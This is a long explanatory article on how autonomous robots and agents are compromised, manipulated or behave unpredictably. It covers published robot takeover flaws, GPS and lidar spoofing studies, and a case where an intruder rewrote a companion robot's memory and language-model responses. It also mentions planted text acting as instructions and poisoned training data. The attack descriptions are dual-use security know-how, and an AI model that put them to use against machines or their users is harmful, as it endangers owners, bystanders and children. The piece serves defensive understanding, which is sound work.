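# Cybersecurity and predictability risks of autonomous machines

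## What are compromise, manipulation and unpredictability in an autonomous machine?

An autonomous machine is a robot, vehicle or software agent that chooses its next action with little or no human involvement. Unlike a thermostat, which answers one measurement with one response fixed by its designer, it picks among many possible actions, often in situations its designers never listed. *Emerging Cyber-Security Issues of Autonomy and the Psychopathology of Intelligent Machines* (Atkinson, 2015) treats the ability to decide "what to do next" as the core of autonomy. The next thing may be a movement, a step in solving a problem, a shift of attention or the adoption of a new goal.

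An autonomous machine can go wrong in three broad ways. In a compromise, an outsider gains control of its software, its accounts or the channel that carries its commands. In manipulation, the software is intact, but false signals, planted instructions or corrupted training lead the machine to act wrongly. Unpredictability means that people cannot tell in advance what the machine will do or when it will fail, even if no outsider interferes. The discussion below covers published findings and the principles behind them, but not attack procedures.

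### The decision cycle

Engineers usually describe an autonomous machine as running a loop in which it senses, estimates its situation, decides, acts and senses again. *Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026), a survey of robots that learn, breaks the loop down further. A task sets a goal and the limits on reaching it. Sensors measure the machine's body and surroundings, software encodes the measurements, a model selects an action, and a controller converts that action into motor commands. New measurements then give evidence of what the motors actually did.

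A worker tells a warehouse robot that hauls carts to bring the blue cart to dock four, and speech software turns the command into text. Cameras and a laser scanner measure the distance to shelves and people, while wheel sensors measure how far the robot has rolled. The software uses the command and these measurements to estimate where the robot is on its stored map, where the blue cart is and whether the aisle is clear. The robot then picks a route and drives, taking new measurements as it goes. A cloud service (software on remote computers run by the operator or manufacturer) sends it new maps, job lists and software updates.

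Similar machines exist. Amazon runs a robot called Proteus at 25 of its US fulfillment centers, where it moves carts that can weigh close to 400 kg. In June 2026 the company announced a version that takes orders in conversational language. "It figures out the priority, the route, the timing," said Scott Dresser, who heads Amazon's robotics division. That version was then still on trial in Amazon's labs, and the company planned to deploy it in Europe in the first half of 2027.

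Every stage of the loop works with incomplete information. A camera image shows the shape of a cart but leaves its weight uncertain. The warehouse also keeps changing while the computer processes the image. If 0.2 seconds pass between an image and the resulting wheel command, a robot moving at 1.5 metres per second travels 30 cm before it acts on that image. The software also cannot examine every possible course of action, so it chooses one that is good enough given its information, computing power and time. Economists and computer scientists call this bounded rationality.

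Mistakes also carry over from one pass of the loop to the next. *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes the cycle as a chain in which each step feeds the next. The software starts with the user's task (blue cart, dock four), whatever the machine holds in memory or looks up, and the current raw sensor reading. It uses these to estimate the state of the world, then reasons about what to do, makes a plan, and produces an action the robot can execute. The action changes the robot's own state and, through that, its surroundings, which supply the next sensor reading. A small error therefore alters the next reading, and the deviation can grow over a long drive.

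A software agent runs the same cycle without a body. It reads emails, web pages, files and the output of other programs instead of sensors, and it acts through tools instead of motors. An agent that manages the warehouse's stock might read an invoice, work out which pallets are missing, place an order and then read the supplier's confirmation. It can also pay the wrong company or erase a database, and its next decision will depend on what it has just changed.

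### The models inside the cycle

Programmers once wrote most of these steps by hand, but neural networks now do many of them. A neural network is a long series of arithmetic operations with adjustable numbers, often billions of them. To train one, engineers run examples through it, measure how far each output is from the one they wanted, and adjust the numbers slightly to shrink the gap, repeating this many times. Nobody writes down the resulting rule, which is spread across the numbers, so an engineer cannot read it like a program. A network trained on enough pictures of shelves will usually recognise a new shelf, but people mostly have to test it to find out whether it recognises one wrapped in reflective film.

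A language model is a neural network that first learns to predict the next fragment of text in a very large body of writing and is then trained to follow instructions. It takes in text and produces text, which can be a plan or a command that another program executes. This is how a language model operates a tool or a robot. In some of the systems that Gao and colleagues survey, the language model only selects among skills the robot already has, such as driving to a place or gripping an object.

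A vision-language-action model goes further and turns camera images and a verbal instruction into robot movements. Robots traditionally had separate modules for perception, planning and control. According to *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026), a survey of such models, single networks that combine these functions are becoming the dominant design for general-purpose robots. This change makes the machine harder to supervise. An engineer can check a modular robot's plan before it moves, but in a vision-language-action model, as Liu and colleagues note, the estimate of the world, the reasoning and the plan may never appear in explicit form.

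How long a fault lasts and how many robots it affects depend partly on whether it enters through an observation, memory or training. A new observation can change a running robot's next action without changing the network's parameters, so a misleading object in an aisle may affect the robot only while the object is in view. A robot can also store a record and reuse it later without retraining, which means a false entry in memory can mislead it until someone removes the entry. Training changes the parameters themselves, and a corrupted training example can affect every robot that runs the resulting model.

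### Three routes to one crash

Suppose the warehouse robot drives its cart into a shelf.

It may have been a compromise, in which someone took over the operator's account for managing the robot and sent it a drive command. Every component would have worked as its builders intended, and the robot would have carried out a valid command sent by an unauthorized person.

The cause may have been manipulation, with the account and the software untouched. A false signal may have made the distance sensor register the shelf as farther away than it was. The language model may have treated the wording of a notice in the aisle as an instruction. Or someone may have corrupted examples months earlier, before the network learned from them.

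It is also possible that nobody interfered. Low sun through the dock door may have washed out the camera image, or the model may have produced a slightly tighter turn in response to an order the robot had carried out a hundred times. Researchers quantify this kind of failure by measuring consistency (how similarly a machine behaves when it repeats a task) and calibration (how well its stated confidence matches its success rate).

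The crash looks the same to a bystander whatever caused it. Liu and colleagues give the example of a robot that fails to detect an obstacle, either through a natural error or because someone designed a printed pattern to defeat its vision system. The physical consequence can be identical. Even without an attacker, it is hard to identify the cause from the visible event alone. Gao and colleagues describe a hypothetical robot whose gripper closes without securing a cup. The robot's estimate of the cup's position may be out of date, the grip may be unsuitable, or the movement may come too late, and an investigator can only tell which from evidence from the separate components. In the shelf example, an investigator would want the login records, the raw sensor data, the text the model had read and several repeat runs under the same conditions. The repair depends on the cause. A better camera might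 help if the sun was responsible, but keeping an intruder out of an account would take a different fix, such as a new password.

Reliability engineers have had terms for this chain of causes for decades. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, a widely used set of definitions published in 2004 by Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, distinguishes failures, errors and faults. A failure occurs when a system stops delivering correct service. An error is the part of the system's internal state that may lead to the failure, and a fault is the cause of the error. In the sensor example, the collision is the failure, the wrong distance in the robot's memory is the error, and the false signal is the fault. The scheme includes both malicious and innocent faults, and it defines a vulnerability as an internal fault that lets an external one do harm.

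That last definition explains why the three routes overlap. If a vision network occasionally mistakes reflective film for open floor, the robot may behave unpredictably in ordinary use, and anyone who notices the weakness could use it to manipulate the robot. Compromise can also lead to manipulation. An intruder in the cloud account might alter the robot's map without touching its controls. Liu and colleagues classify such mixed cases by the first boundary the attacker crosses, regardless of where the damage appears. By that rule, the attack on the map begins as a compromise, even though the robot then runs sound software on false information.

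### Safety and security

A machine is safe if it does not harm its surroundings and secure if outsiders cannot make it misbehave. Mayoral Vilches, Usategui San Juan and colleagues (2019), in *Introducing the Robot Vulnerability Database (RVD)*, distinguish the two by direction: safety concerns the damage a robot may do to its environment, and security aims to keep the environment from disturbing the robot. *Not All Anquan Is the Same* (2026), a proposal to clarify Chinese engineering vocabulary, makes the same distinction. Liu and colleagues instead distinguish them by intent, and reserve "security" for protection against deliberate adversaries. In practice, the two approaches rarely lead to different classifications. If an intruder steers a robot into a worker, the incident is both a security breach and a safety accident under either approach.

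Security and safety are closely linked in a machine that moves, because a security failure can injure someone. In an office computer they can stay fairly separate, since a stolen spreadsheet injures no one directly. Sabouri (2026), in *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots*, calculates that a 50 kg four-legged robot moving at 3 metres per second carries about 225 joules of kinetic energy, roughly that of a 15 kg weight falling from 1.5 metres and enough to injure someone severely. By the same formula, $\tfrac{1}{2}mv^2$, a 400 kg cart carries as much at just over 1 metre per second, which is slower than most people walk. An attacker may not need to issue a command, because a delay that would only annoy an office worker can be a hazard in a moving machine. Sabouri notes that a communication delay of 50 milliseconds can make a remotely operated four-legged robot miss a step on a staircase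 and fall.

Standards bodies have begun to write this connection into their rules. The 2025 edition of ISO 10218-1, the international safety standard for industrial robots, replaced the 2011 edition. ANSI, the American standards institute, reports that the new edition adds requirements for cybersecurity where it affects the robots' safety.

Measures that serve safety can weaken security. *Not All Anquan Is the Same* lists remote diagnostic interfaces, emergency maintenance passwords and over-the-air software updates, which help an operator fix a dangerous fault quickly but also give outsiders more ways to attack. Without the warehouse robot's cloud link, for example, a known braking defect might go unrepaired for weeks, but the link also lets whoever controls the update service reach the brakes of every robot in the fleet.

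### Attack surface, threat model and fault mode

The cloud link is one part of the robot's *attack surface*, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines in its glossary as the points on a system's boundary where an attacker can try to enter, cause an effect or extract data. For the warehouse robot, these include the wireless connection, the operator's account, the maintenance port, the microphone, the cameras, any text the cameras can read and the data used to train its networks. Liu and colleagues count twelve such surfaces on robots built around large pretrained models, from the model's suppliers to the motor commands. Of the 58 attack studies they collected up to August 2026, 29 involved the sensors and only 2 involved the machine's memory and reference material. They warn that these figures reflect what researchers chose to study and don't measure how often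 real attacks occur.

New abilities tend to enlarge the attack surface. *Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this by arranging machines in layers. An attacker can target a face-recognition gate only through its sensor input. A museum guide robot adds conversation, a self-driving car adds route planning, and a robot arm adds physical contact. The outermost layer consists of robots that have lasting memory and use software tools, where a weakness in any inner layer can spread outward. Teaching the warehouse robot to understand speech made it easier to direct, but it also meant that an attacker could use ordinary sentences to move a 400 kg cart.

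No attacker can reach all of this at once. A threat model states who the attacker is and what they can reach. NIST's *threat modeling* entry defines it as a form of risk assessment that covers both the attack and defense sides of a system, and NIST (2025) classifies attackers on machine learning by their goals, capabilities and knowledge. Liu and colleagues use four levels of access. A black-box attacker can speak to the machine, place objects near it and watch what it does. A gray-box attacker also knows something about its design. A white-box attacker has the network's parameters or its training data, and a system-level attacker can reach network links, passwords or cloud services. Some attacks also require physical closeness; a visitor with a sheet of paper has to stand in the aisle, while a thief with a stolen password does not. A claim that a robot is secure means little unless it specifies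 the attacker. Likewise, an attack that succeeded with full knowledge of a network's parameters may fail for a stranger who has only a sticker.

A fault mode is a characteristic way in which a system can fail, whoever or whatever triggers it. The International Electrotechnical Commission prefers the term "failure mode" in its online dictionary, Electropedia, which gives the examples of a valve that does not open, an engine that does not start and a software timer that runs out too early. The warehouse robot shares many fault modes with a forklift. Others arise from its ability to choose, such as stopping for an obstacle that is not there or following an old order after a new one has replaced it. Atkinson argued that autonomy creates fault modes unknown in other kinds of automation.

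## How do outsiders take control of autonomous machines?

Most of the takeovers that researchers published in 2026 went through the machine's Bluetooth setup, its phone app or the maker's cloud service. These parts relay the owner's commands, and they will also relay a stranger's if they don't check where a command came from. An outsider who wants to drive the warehouse robot into a shelf therefore seldom has to fool its neural network.

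In the best-known early demonstration, in 2015, the security researchers Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek broke into a Jeep Cherokee over the mobile phone network. They got in through the dashboard entertainment system, which let them send messages to the parts that control the engine, brakes and steering. They cut power to the wheels while a journalist was driving the Jeep on a highway. Fiat Chrysler recalled 1.4 million vehicles. The Jeep made almost no decisions of its own, so the case concerns remote control more than autonomy, but the pattern has lasted. A convenience feature was connected to an outside network, and the parts that moved the car accepted any message from inside it.

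### Why a login flaw moves a body

Before acting on a message, a well-designed machine checks who sent it (authentication), whether that sender may command this particular machine (authorization), and whether anyone altered the message on the way. The last check uses cryptographic keys, which are secret numbers that only the rightful parties should hold. A system can perform one of these checks and skip another. For example, the warehouse's cloud service might require a password from every user but then let any logged-in user command any robot.

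A robot sends camera images and receives commands over much the same connections, so one skipped security check can expose both. The controller that drives the motors cannot detect whether a well-formed command came from the wrong person. Some flaws give an intruder root access, or unrestricted control of a computer. An intruder with root access to the computer that runs a robot's legs can also override any speed limit that exists only in software. Autonomy makes an intrusion easier to exploit, because someone who can assign jobs to a warehouse robot does not need to know how to steer it.

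In a survey of remotely controlled four-legged robots, Sabouri notes that authentication at one layer of a robot's communications does not automatically extend to adjacent layers. For example, a strong password on the phone app does not protect a maintenance page that anyone on the Wi-Fi can open.

In an initial study of robots in 2017, Cerrudo and Apa of the security firm IOActive found nearly 50 flaws, including insecure communications, faulty authentication and weak cryptography. In 2020, the US cybersecurity agency CISA issued an alert, *Robot Motion Servers*, about the programs that send movement commands to industrial robot arms. The alert warned that these programs did not adequately check whether incoming data was authentic, and that robots from many manufacturers had this weakness.

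### Missing login checks and open wireless setup

The Vision 60 is a four-legged robot that Ghost Robotics makes for armed forces and security teams. Spanish researchers found three high-severity flaws in version 5.5.0 of its controller app. *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (Modern Robotics & A.I., 2026) summarizes the advisory published by INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute. Anyone connected to the robot's internal Wi-Fi could open its administration page without a login, watch through its cameras, steer it and trigger its emergency stop. A modified app could also join the real operator's live session unnoticed.

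The remaining flaw could let an attacker disconnect the operator and prevent them from regaining control. NIST's *CVE-2026-12991 Detail* (2026), the official US record, attributes it to the lack of any cryptographic check on messages between operator and robot. To exploit either this flaw or the open administration page, an attacker has to be on the robot's own network, which usually means being within radio range. INCIBE's advisory reported no fix. The consequences may also be worse for a walking robot than for a wheeled one, because a wheeled robot can stop where it is, while a walking one, as Sabouri points out, has to keep balancing.

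A 2020 record in GCVE, a public catalogue of software flaws, covers the MiR100 and MiR200, mobile robots made by the Danish company MiR. Their wireless interface came with default usernames and passwords that MiR had printed in its user guides. If a robot's owner hadn't changed these logins, anyone who had read a guide could take control of it. According to the record, even beginners could carry out the attack.

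Wireless setup is harder to secure than a password page because a new robot has no owner yet. To join its buyer's Wi-Fi, it must accept messages from a phone it has never been paired with, and a careless design keeps accepting them from any phone nearby. The Chinese manufacturer Unitree has had this problem more than once. In September 2025, IEEE RAS's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* reported an open wireless setup on four Unitree models.

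On 27 August 2026 the security researcher Olivier Laflamme published two more ways to gain root access, this time on the G1 EDU, a version of Unitree's humanoid robot. Both reach the computer that controls the robot's movement. An attacker can use one from the robot's local network and the other from within Bluetooth range, without pairing. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-76640* (2026) classifies the Bluetooth flaw as missing authentication for a critical function.

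The Bluetooth attack Laflamme demonstrated depended on a secret key belonging to the target robot, according to The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026). Unitree's cloud service supplied that key to anyone with a valid Unitree account, without checking that they owned the robot. The INCIBE record's description of the attack as needing no credentials is therefore slightly overstated. The attack relied on both an open wireless setup and an overly broad cloud permission, and either one alone would have been less serious.

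Unitree added the ownership check in July 2026, before Laflamme published, and he said this stopped the attack as he had demonstrated it. According to Modern Robotics & A.I., Unitree released new firmware (the software built into the robot) on 1 September to address the faults on the robot itself. The firmware reportedly blocks the attack, but Laflamme had not checked it. He had tried passing the attack between robots only with two G1s in one room. Nobody has confirmed whether the flaws affect other Unitree models.

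### Shared keys

If a maker puts the same key in every robot, anyone who buys one robot and extracts its key can use that key against all the others. Sabouri compared commercial robot dogs and found that Boston Dynamics gives each Spot robot its own keys, while Unitree's machines have had credential flaws that affected whole fleets.

This mistake is especially serious in firmware updates, since an update can replace everything the robot does. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-1442* (2026) describes a flaw in how Unitree protected its updates. Outsiders could obtain the key material, alter an update and have a robot accept it as genuine. The flaw appeared to affect everything the company was selling on 26 February 2026. According to the same record, nobody had publicly documented a way to install an altered update without the owner's knowledge. CISA's assessment, reproduced by GCVE (2026), rated the potential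 technical impact as total but listed only a proof of concept and no real attack.

### One cloud service, thousands of machines

Many home robots receive commands through the manufacturer's cloud servers, which pass messages between the robot and its owner's phone. This lets the owner start a vacuum from the office, but it also means the servers must check which customer owns which robot. If they don't, one customer's credentials can work on everyone's robots.

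In February 2026, Sammy Azdoufal, a software engineer based in Spain, accidentally gained access to other people's robot vacuums. He wanted to steer his new DJI Romo vacuum with a game controller, and he used an AI coding assistant to work out how it communicated with DJI's servers. Fortune (2026) reports that the servers accepted the security token for his own vacuum as proof that he owned nearly 7,000 of them, in 24 countries. Popular Science's *Man accidentally gains control of 7,000 robot vacuums* reports that the token gave him access to live camera feeds, microphone audio, maps and status data. Most of what the reports describe is watching and listening, although several headlines say that he took control of the vacuums.

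Azdoufal took his findings to The Verge, a technology news site. DJI said it had already been working on a fix, and it sent out automatic updates. SlashGear's *Security Flaw Lets Tinkerer Accidentally Take Over An Army Of Robot Vacuums* notes that some problems remained at the time, including a way to view video without the security PIN. DJI reportedly paid him $30,000.

The Shark vacuums had a similar flaw, with more direct evidence of physical control. Each vacuum used a digital certificate, a kind of electronic identity card, to connect to servers that its maker, SharkNinja, rented from Amazon. The certificates' permissions were much too broad. A researcher known as tokay0 bought two vacuums and used the certificate from one to control the other remotely. On models with the necessary hardware, he could also get the live camera picture, the stored map of the home and the Wi-Fi password.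 Modern Robotics & A.I. reports that the company fixed the problem on its servers by 20 July 2026, so owners did not have to install anything.

Energize Lab makes a small talking companion robot called Eiliko. In October 2026 The Verge reported that Azdoufal had accessed 13 million conversations from about 68,000 of the robots, apparently the company's entire active fleet. According to TechSpot's *Eiliko robot maker Energize Lab left its entire fleet of 68,000 robots* (2026), the data included more than 31,000 profiles of children. After a Verge reporter bought an Eiliko and talked to it for ten minutes, Azdoufal had the full transcript within minutes.

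Azdoufal then changed the memory of the reporter's robot and the way its language model responded. The robot told the reporter that her parents had died in a car accident, and in a later test it produced sexually explicit commands. Some of its safeguards still worked, and it advised against getting into a stranger's car. This was a compromise under the rule that Liu and colleagues use for mixed cases, because the intruder came in through the cloud service, even though the harm came from a language model working on false information. Azdoufal altered only one robot, but he said an attacker could do the same to the whole fleet at once, which is plausible given his access but untested.

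Bliźniuk (2026) reports in *Ta zabawka może szpiegować wasze dzieci. Słodki robot nie dba o prywatność* that Energize Lab did not answer Azdoufal and the journalists, who wrote to more than a dozen company addresses and contacted employees on LinkedIn. His article of 19 October mentions no fix.

As with the warehouse robot's cloud link, a central service makes repairs easier but adds a risk. SharkNinja could close its flaw for every owner in one operation, whereas a flaw in a robot's own firmware lasts until each owner updates. But even if the service's permissions are perfectly set, a thief with the right employee's password would not need to find a flaw in any robot. Sabouri recounts that in 2025 researchers revealed a tunnelling service called CloudSail, through which Unitree robots stayed continuously connected to the manufacturer's servers, potentially without the operator's knowledge.

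### Seen, controllable and attacked

tokay0 watched one region of the Shark network for 24 hours and saw more than 1.5 million serial numbers. About 674,000 of those devices sent a type of reply associated with the command feature. He is known to have commanded only one vacuum without holding its credentials, and he owned it. Many of the 674,000 would probably have obeyed too, since the same permissions applied across the region, but he could hardly have tested that without accessing strangers' devices without permission.

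In their work on the Jeep, Miller and Valasek likewise estimated that as many as 471,000 vehicles on the road had a vulnerable entertainment system, though they had driven only a few cars themselves.

Finding a machine on the internet is even weaker evidence that outsiders can take control of it. *Scanning the Internet for ROS* (2018) searched for machines running the Robot Operating System, a free software framework common in research laboratories, and found over 100 publicly accessible hosts. The framework's designers deliberately left out security mechanisms, and its central program trusts any other program that connects to it. Some of the hosts were only simulators. Others appeared to be real robots that a stranger could have moved in dangerous ways, but a simulated arm and a real one can look the same over a network.

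### The Robotic Hacking Community's database

Single cases show little about how common each type of weakness is. An open database released on 2 December 2026 collects published flaws in robots, drones and the AI programs that run them. Its makers, the Robotic Hacking Community, have ties to DEF CON, a yearly hacker conference. Modern Robotics & A.I. reports the group's first analysis, which uses data up to 16 November.

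| What the group counted | Records | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Attack possible over a network or from nearby | 897 of 1,134 assessed | 79.1% |
| Robot-specific: attack over a network, with no login and no action by the user | 167 of 255 | 65.5% |
| Robot-specific: confirmed evidence of a fix | 127 of 255 | 49.8% |
| Robot-specific: possible serious effects on physical safety, in the group's own judgement | 81 of 255 | 31.8% |

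Only 8 of the 1,134 flaws required someone to touch the hardware. The other 229 are presumably what the standard scoring system calls local attacks, where the intruder already has some access to the machine's software. The figure of 897 covers attackers on another continent as well as those who, like Laflamme, have to be within Bluetooth range.

The share of robot flaws with a confirmed fix is low compared with the 90% that the group found for AI software. Some of the other 128 robot flaws may also have been fixed, because a company may repair a flaw without announcing it or release an update that nobody outside the company has tested, as with the September G1 firmware. An owner who cannot find out whether a flaw is fixed still has to treat the robot as vulnerable.

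These percentages describe published records, and publication is selective. Researchers buy robots they can afford, so they test vacuums and Unitree's robot dogs more often than surgical robots or military vehicles. They look for remote attacks because those are more serious and often earn larger rewards. A manufacturer that invites reports will collect more records than one that ignores them, whatever the quality of their products. The database therefore shows that most known flaws can be reached without touching the machine, but not that 79% of robots are open to remote attack, or even that 79% of all flaws, known and unknown, are remote.

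The number of records will probably also rise regardless of robot quality, because searching for flaws is getting easier. Azdoufal needed only a coding assistant to get into DJI's servers. The day the database appeared, Anthropic reported that its Claude models, given a body of code and no hints, had found 11 of 21 known historical bugs.

VicOne's role in the project also calls for some caution, because the security vendor can help find flaws in robots, number and catalogue them, and sell protection against them. VicOne helped build the database and sells security testing to robot makers. It is also one of the bodies that assign official numbers to flaws in robots, according to its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*. Its researchers organize the community's Robotic Hacking Village, according to the community's profile on CTFtime, a site that lists hacking competitions. At DEF CON in August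 2026, the village hosted a contest built around VicOne's "Physical AI Safety Stress Test".

This commercial interest is common in the security industry and doesn't make the counts wrong. Anyone can check the number of records marked "network" against the public entries. The 81 flaws with possible serious physical effects are harder to check, because they rest on the group's judgement of what a robot might do under an intruder's control, and a firm that sells robot security benefits from a high number. The group stresses that the figure is its own analysis and not a count of proven attacks.

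There is too little independent research to settle the question. Sabouri graded the roughly 130 sources in the survey by how directly they bear on robot dogs, and only 15 reported tests on one. Another 74 came from related fields such as drones and self-driving cars, and the rest were mostly company documents and vulnerability notices.

### Have criminals attacked robots?

Researchers carried out all the 2026 takeovers described above, mostly on machines that they or a cooperating journalist owned. There is little public evidence of hostile takeovers. CISA catalogues flaws that attackers have used, and *openrobotics robot operating system Vulnerabilities* shows that none of the 33 Robot Operating System flaws published since 2020 are in that catalogue. Code to exploit 22 of the 33 is public, so a lack of tools does not explain their absence. CraftedSignal's *Unitree G1 EDU Firmware BLE Authentication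 Bypass and RCE* (2026) recorded in August that the G1's Bluetooth flaw was not in the catalogue either. A critical flaw in Unitree's Go2 robot dog, rated 9.4 out of 10 for severity, followed in October, and OffSeq's *CVE-2026-115995* (2026) lists it as not known to be exploited.

The title of the security company Rescana's notice on the G1 flaws, *Critical Active Exploitation Alert*, conflicts with the other records. But the notice's summary describes what the flaws would enable an attacker to do and identifies no victim, so the title is weak evidence against those records.

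The empty catalogue is not strong evidence of safety, though, because it records only attacks that somebody noticed, traced to a particular flaw and reported. Few households would examine a robot vacuum that behaved oddly, and a warehouse might well log a hijacked robot's crash as a navigation error.

In May 2024, intruders took over Ecovacs Deebot X2 robot vacuums in several US cities, drove them around their owners' homes and shouted racist abuse through the speakers, Australia's ABC News reported that October. Ecovacs blamed credential stuffing, in which attackers try passwords stolen from other websites. If the company was right, the intruders got in because owners had reused passwords, and they didn't need a flaw in the vacuum's software.

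## Can false sensor signals mislead a machine?

Someone without access to a machine's software can still change what the machine does by changing what its sensors pick up. A sensor measures something simple, such as when a pulse arrives or how bright a patch of light is. The software infers the rest from assumptions about what produced the signal. If those assumptions are false, the machine can take the wrong action even when every later step works properly.

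The login and key checks that stop many takeovers don't protect against false sensor signals. Cao, Xiao and colleagues (2019) explained in *Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* that a false signal enters through the same physical channel as a true one. The attacker doesn't touch the sensor or alter the data it sends, so a cryptographic check would correctly confirm that the data came from the sensor unaltered.

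### Satellite navigation

A GPS receiver measures when radio signals arrive. Each satellite broadcasts its position and the time at which it sent the signal, and the receiver multiplies the travel time by the speed of light to get a distance. A timing error of one microsecond therefore makes that distance wrong by

$$299{,}792{,}458\ \text{m/s} \times 0.000001\ \text{s} \approx 300\ \text{m}.$$

The receiver's own clock is not accurate enough for this, so the software treats the clock error as a fourth unknown, alongside latitude, longitude and height, and needs at least four satellites to solve for them all. A delay that affects every signal equally changes only the clock correction, but delays that differ between satellites shift the calculated position.

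The calculation assumes that the signals came straight from the satellites. A civilian receiver usually can't check this, because GPS signals for civilian use are typically neither encrypted nor authenticated, as Raymaker, Von Brock and colleagues (2026) note in *She Spoofed Sea Ships by the Sea Shore*. The signals are also weak when they reach the ground, so a nearby transmitter can overpower them. Jamming drowns them in noise, and the receiver loses its position. Spoofing replaces them with counterfeits, and the receiver goes on computing a position, but a false one. The airlines' trade association rates spoofing as the greater danger in IATA's *GNSS Radio Frequency Interference Safety Risk Assessment* (2026), since crews take longer to notice it and sometimes get no cockpit warning. (GNSS is the general term for GPS and its Russian, Chinese and European counterparts.)

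Both kinds of interference have become common in aviation. In March, IATA (2026) announced that reports of jamming were 67% higher in 2025 than in 2023, and reports of spoofing were 193% higher. IATA also counts lost GPS signals in data that aircraft record automatically. These losses rose from 28.1 per 1,000 flights in 2021 to 56.1 in 2024, but only to a provisional 57.1 in 2025. The two measures are compatible, because crews may have become more willing to file reports, which would exaggerate the rise in interference, and because the count of lost signals does not measure spoofing, which IATA is still developing a way to count in the recorded data.

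IATA considers armed forces the largest source of deliberate interference with civil flights. On 14 May 2026, an air ambulance crashed into a mountainside in New Mexico, killing four people, while the US military was jamming GPS in the area. The jamming may have contributed to the crew's loss of navigation, according to the U.S. Department of the Interior's *GPS Interference Testing* (2026). The investigators' report is only preliminary, and pilots had received a warning to expect the jamming, according to Funk's *Military jamming disrupted a medical plane's GPS system before it crashed* (2026). Some tests at the range involve spoofing, which uses counterfeit signals, according to the University of Texas Radionavigation Laboratory's *NTSB Investigates GPS Jamming in New Mexico Plane Crash* (2026). The Army put jammers around the edge of the range so that civilian aircraft would receive no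 GPS position rather than a false one.

Raymaker and colleagues looked for spoofing in the positions that more than 367,000 ships broadcast between late November 2024 and early February 2025. Their software predicted each ship's next position from its speed and heading. It flagged ships that appeared on land, moved faster than 60 knots or turned up more than 5 km from the prediction. A broken transponder can cause any of these errors on one ship, so the researchers then searched for places where many ships showed these errors together. They found 31 persistent hotspots and strong evidence of spoofing in at least 22 of them.

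One hotspot was in the Red Sea off Sudan, where the container ship MSC Antonia ran aground in May 2025 after a spoofing incident and stayed stuck for more than five weeks. The same pattern had appeared there in January. The method probably undercounts spoofing, because a displacement of a few hundred metres, enough to put a ship on a reef, would pass all three tests.

During the 2026 war with Iran, spoofing and jamming affected roughly 1,100 ships around the Strait of Hormuz. Inside GNSS's *GNSS Interference Complicates Navigation as Hormuz Shipping Disruption Deepens* describes ships whose reported positions were at airports and over a nuclear power plant. The Joint Maritime Information Center, which advises merchant shipping, recorded less interference in May than in March but still described it as recurring in August.

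These ships and aircraft had crews, who could look out the window or call a controller. JMIC advises ships in the region not to rely entirely on electronic navigation or the autopilot. A delivery drone has nobody on board to check its position, so it has no fallback unless its designers have given it another way to determine where it is.

### Lidar

Satellite signals barely reach the inside of a warehouse, so a robot there can navigate by lidar, a laser scanner that many driverless cars also use. A lidar fires short laser pulses and times their echoes. The light travels out and back, so the distance is half the travel time multiplied by the speed of light, $d = ct/2$. An echo after 100 nanoseconds means the object is 15 metres away, and a timing error of one nanosecond changes the measured distance by 15 cm. Many measurements in different directions make up a point cloud, a three-dimensional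 picture of the surroundings.

A lidar measures distance correctly only if the light coming back is its own pulse and returned directly from the object it hit. Laser light from another source violates the first condition and can add points where there is nothing, or swamp the sensor so that a real object disappears from the point cloud.

Early experiments were a poor guide to newer sensors. Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues (2024) tested nine lidar models in *LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen* and criticized a recent line of research for considering only one. Many newer models vary the timing of their pulses, and some give each pulse a recognizable pattern, called a fingerprint. Manufacturers introduced these features to stop lidars on nearby cars from interfering with one another, but they also defeat or weaken several older attacks.

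The same group then ran tests at road speeds in *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle* (Sato, Suzuki and colleagues, 2025). A person drove a lidar-equipped car past a pedestrian standing at the roadside while equipment beside the road interfered with the sensor. At 60 km/h, the attack hid the pedestrian from the detection software at least 96% of the time until the car was 20 metres away, which is its braking distance at that speed, excluding reaction time. With no attack, the software detected the pedestrian every time at 20 to 30 metres.

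The test of a lidar with pulse fingerprinting shows little about whether fingerprinting protects a pedestrian at braking distance. The attack succeeded every time at distances down to 40 metres, but only half the time at 20 to 30 metres. However, at that closer range, the detection software used with the sensor found the pedestrian in just 49% of cases even without an attack.

In another experiment, the open-source driving software Autoware.ai controlled a small research vehicle. Normally the vehicle stopped 7 metres short of an inflatable mock car. Under attack, it failed to detect the mock car and ran into it at no more than 5 km/h. In another run, at up to 15 km/h, it stopped for a wall that did not exist. Sato and colleagues did not test a commercial robotaxi, and they acknowledge that operators such as Waymo may have their own defences. Before publishing, they informed companies that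 use lidar.

Much of the other evidence also comes from older software. According to *ATLAS* (2026), a set of standard tests for misled lidars, most evaluations still use early detectors that judge each scan on its own. Newer designs, including those that combine successive scans, have had little testing, so it is unclear whether they would do better.

A machine also uses lidar to work out where it is, by matching each new scan to earlier ones or to a stored map. An error in this matching can put the machine in the wrong place on its map, even if every obstacle detector works. In *SLAMSpoof*, Nagata, Koide and colleagues (2025) used false signals to cause position errors of more than 4.2 metres, wider than a typical traffic lane, in three popular positioning methods on ground vehicles. Places with many distinctive features had offered some protection, because plenty of true points remained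 for matching, but in 2026 the group reported in *D-SLAMSpoof* that its attack also worked in city streets and indoor spaces.

*MirrorDrift* (2026) used a moving mirror to divert the lidar's own pulses, with no outside light source. This produced position errors of up to 6.03 metres on a current car lidar with built-in protection against interference. Fingerprinting the pulses does not prevent the attack, because the returning pulse is genuine. The error arises because the lidar calculates distance as if the pulse had come straight back.

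Sato and colleagues expect software to recognize a jammed scan fairly easily from its random pattern, but recovering the scene is much harder. According to *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks* (2026), the jammed point cloud contains almost no information for rebuilding the scene, and the proposed remedy uses a fuller recording of the returning light. A car without that remedy could detect that part of its view was unusable, but not whether a pedestrian was standing there.

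### Cameras

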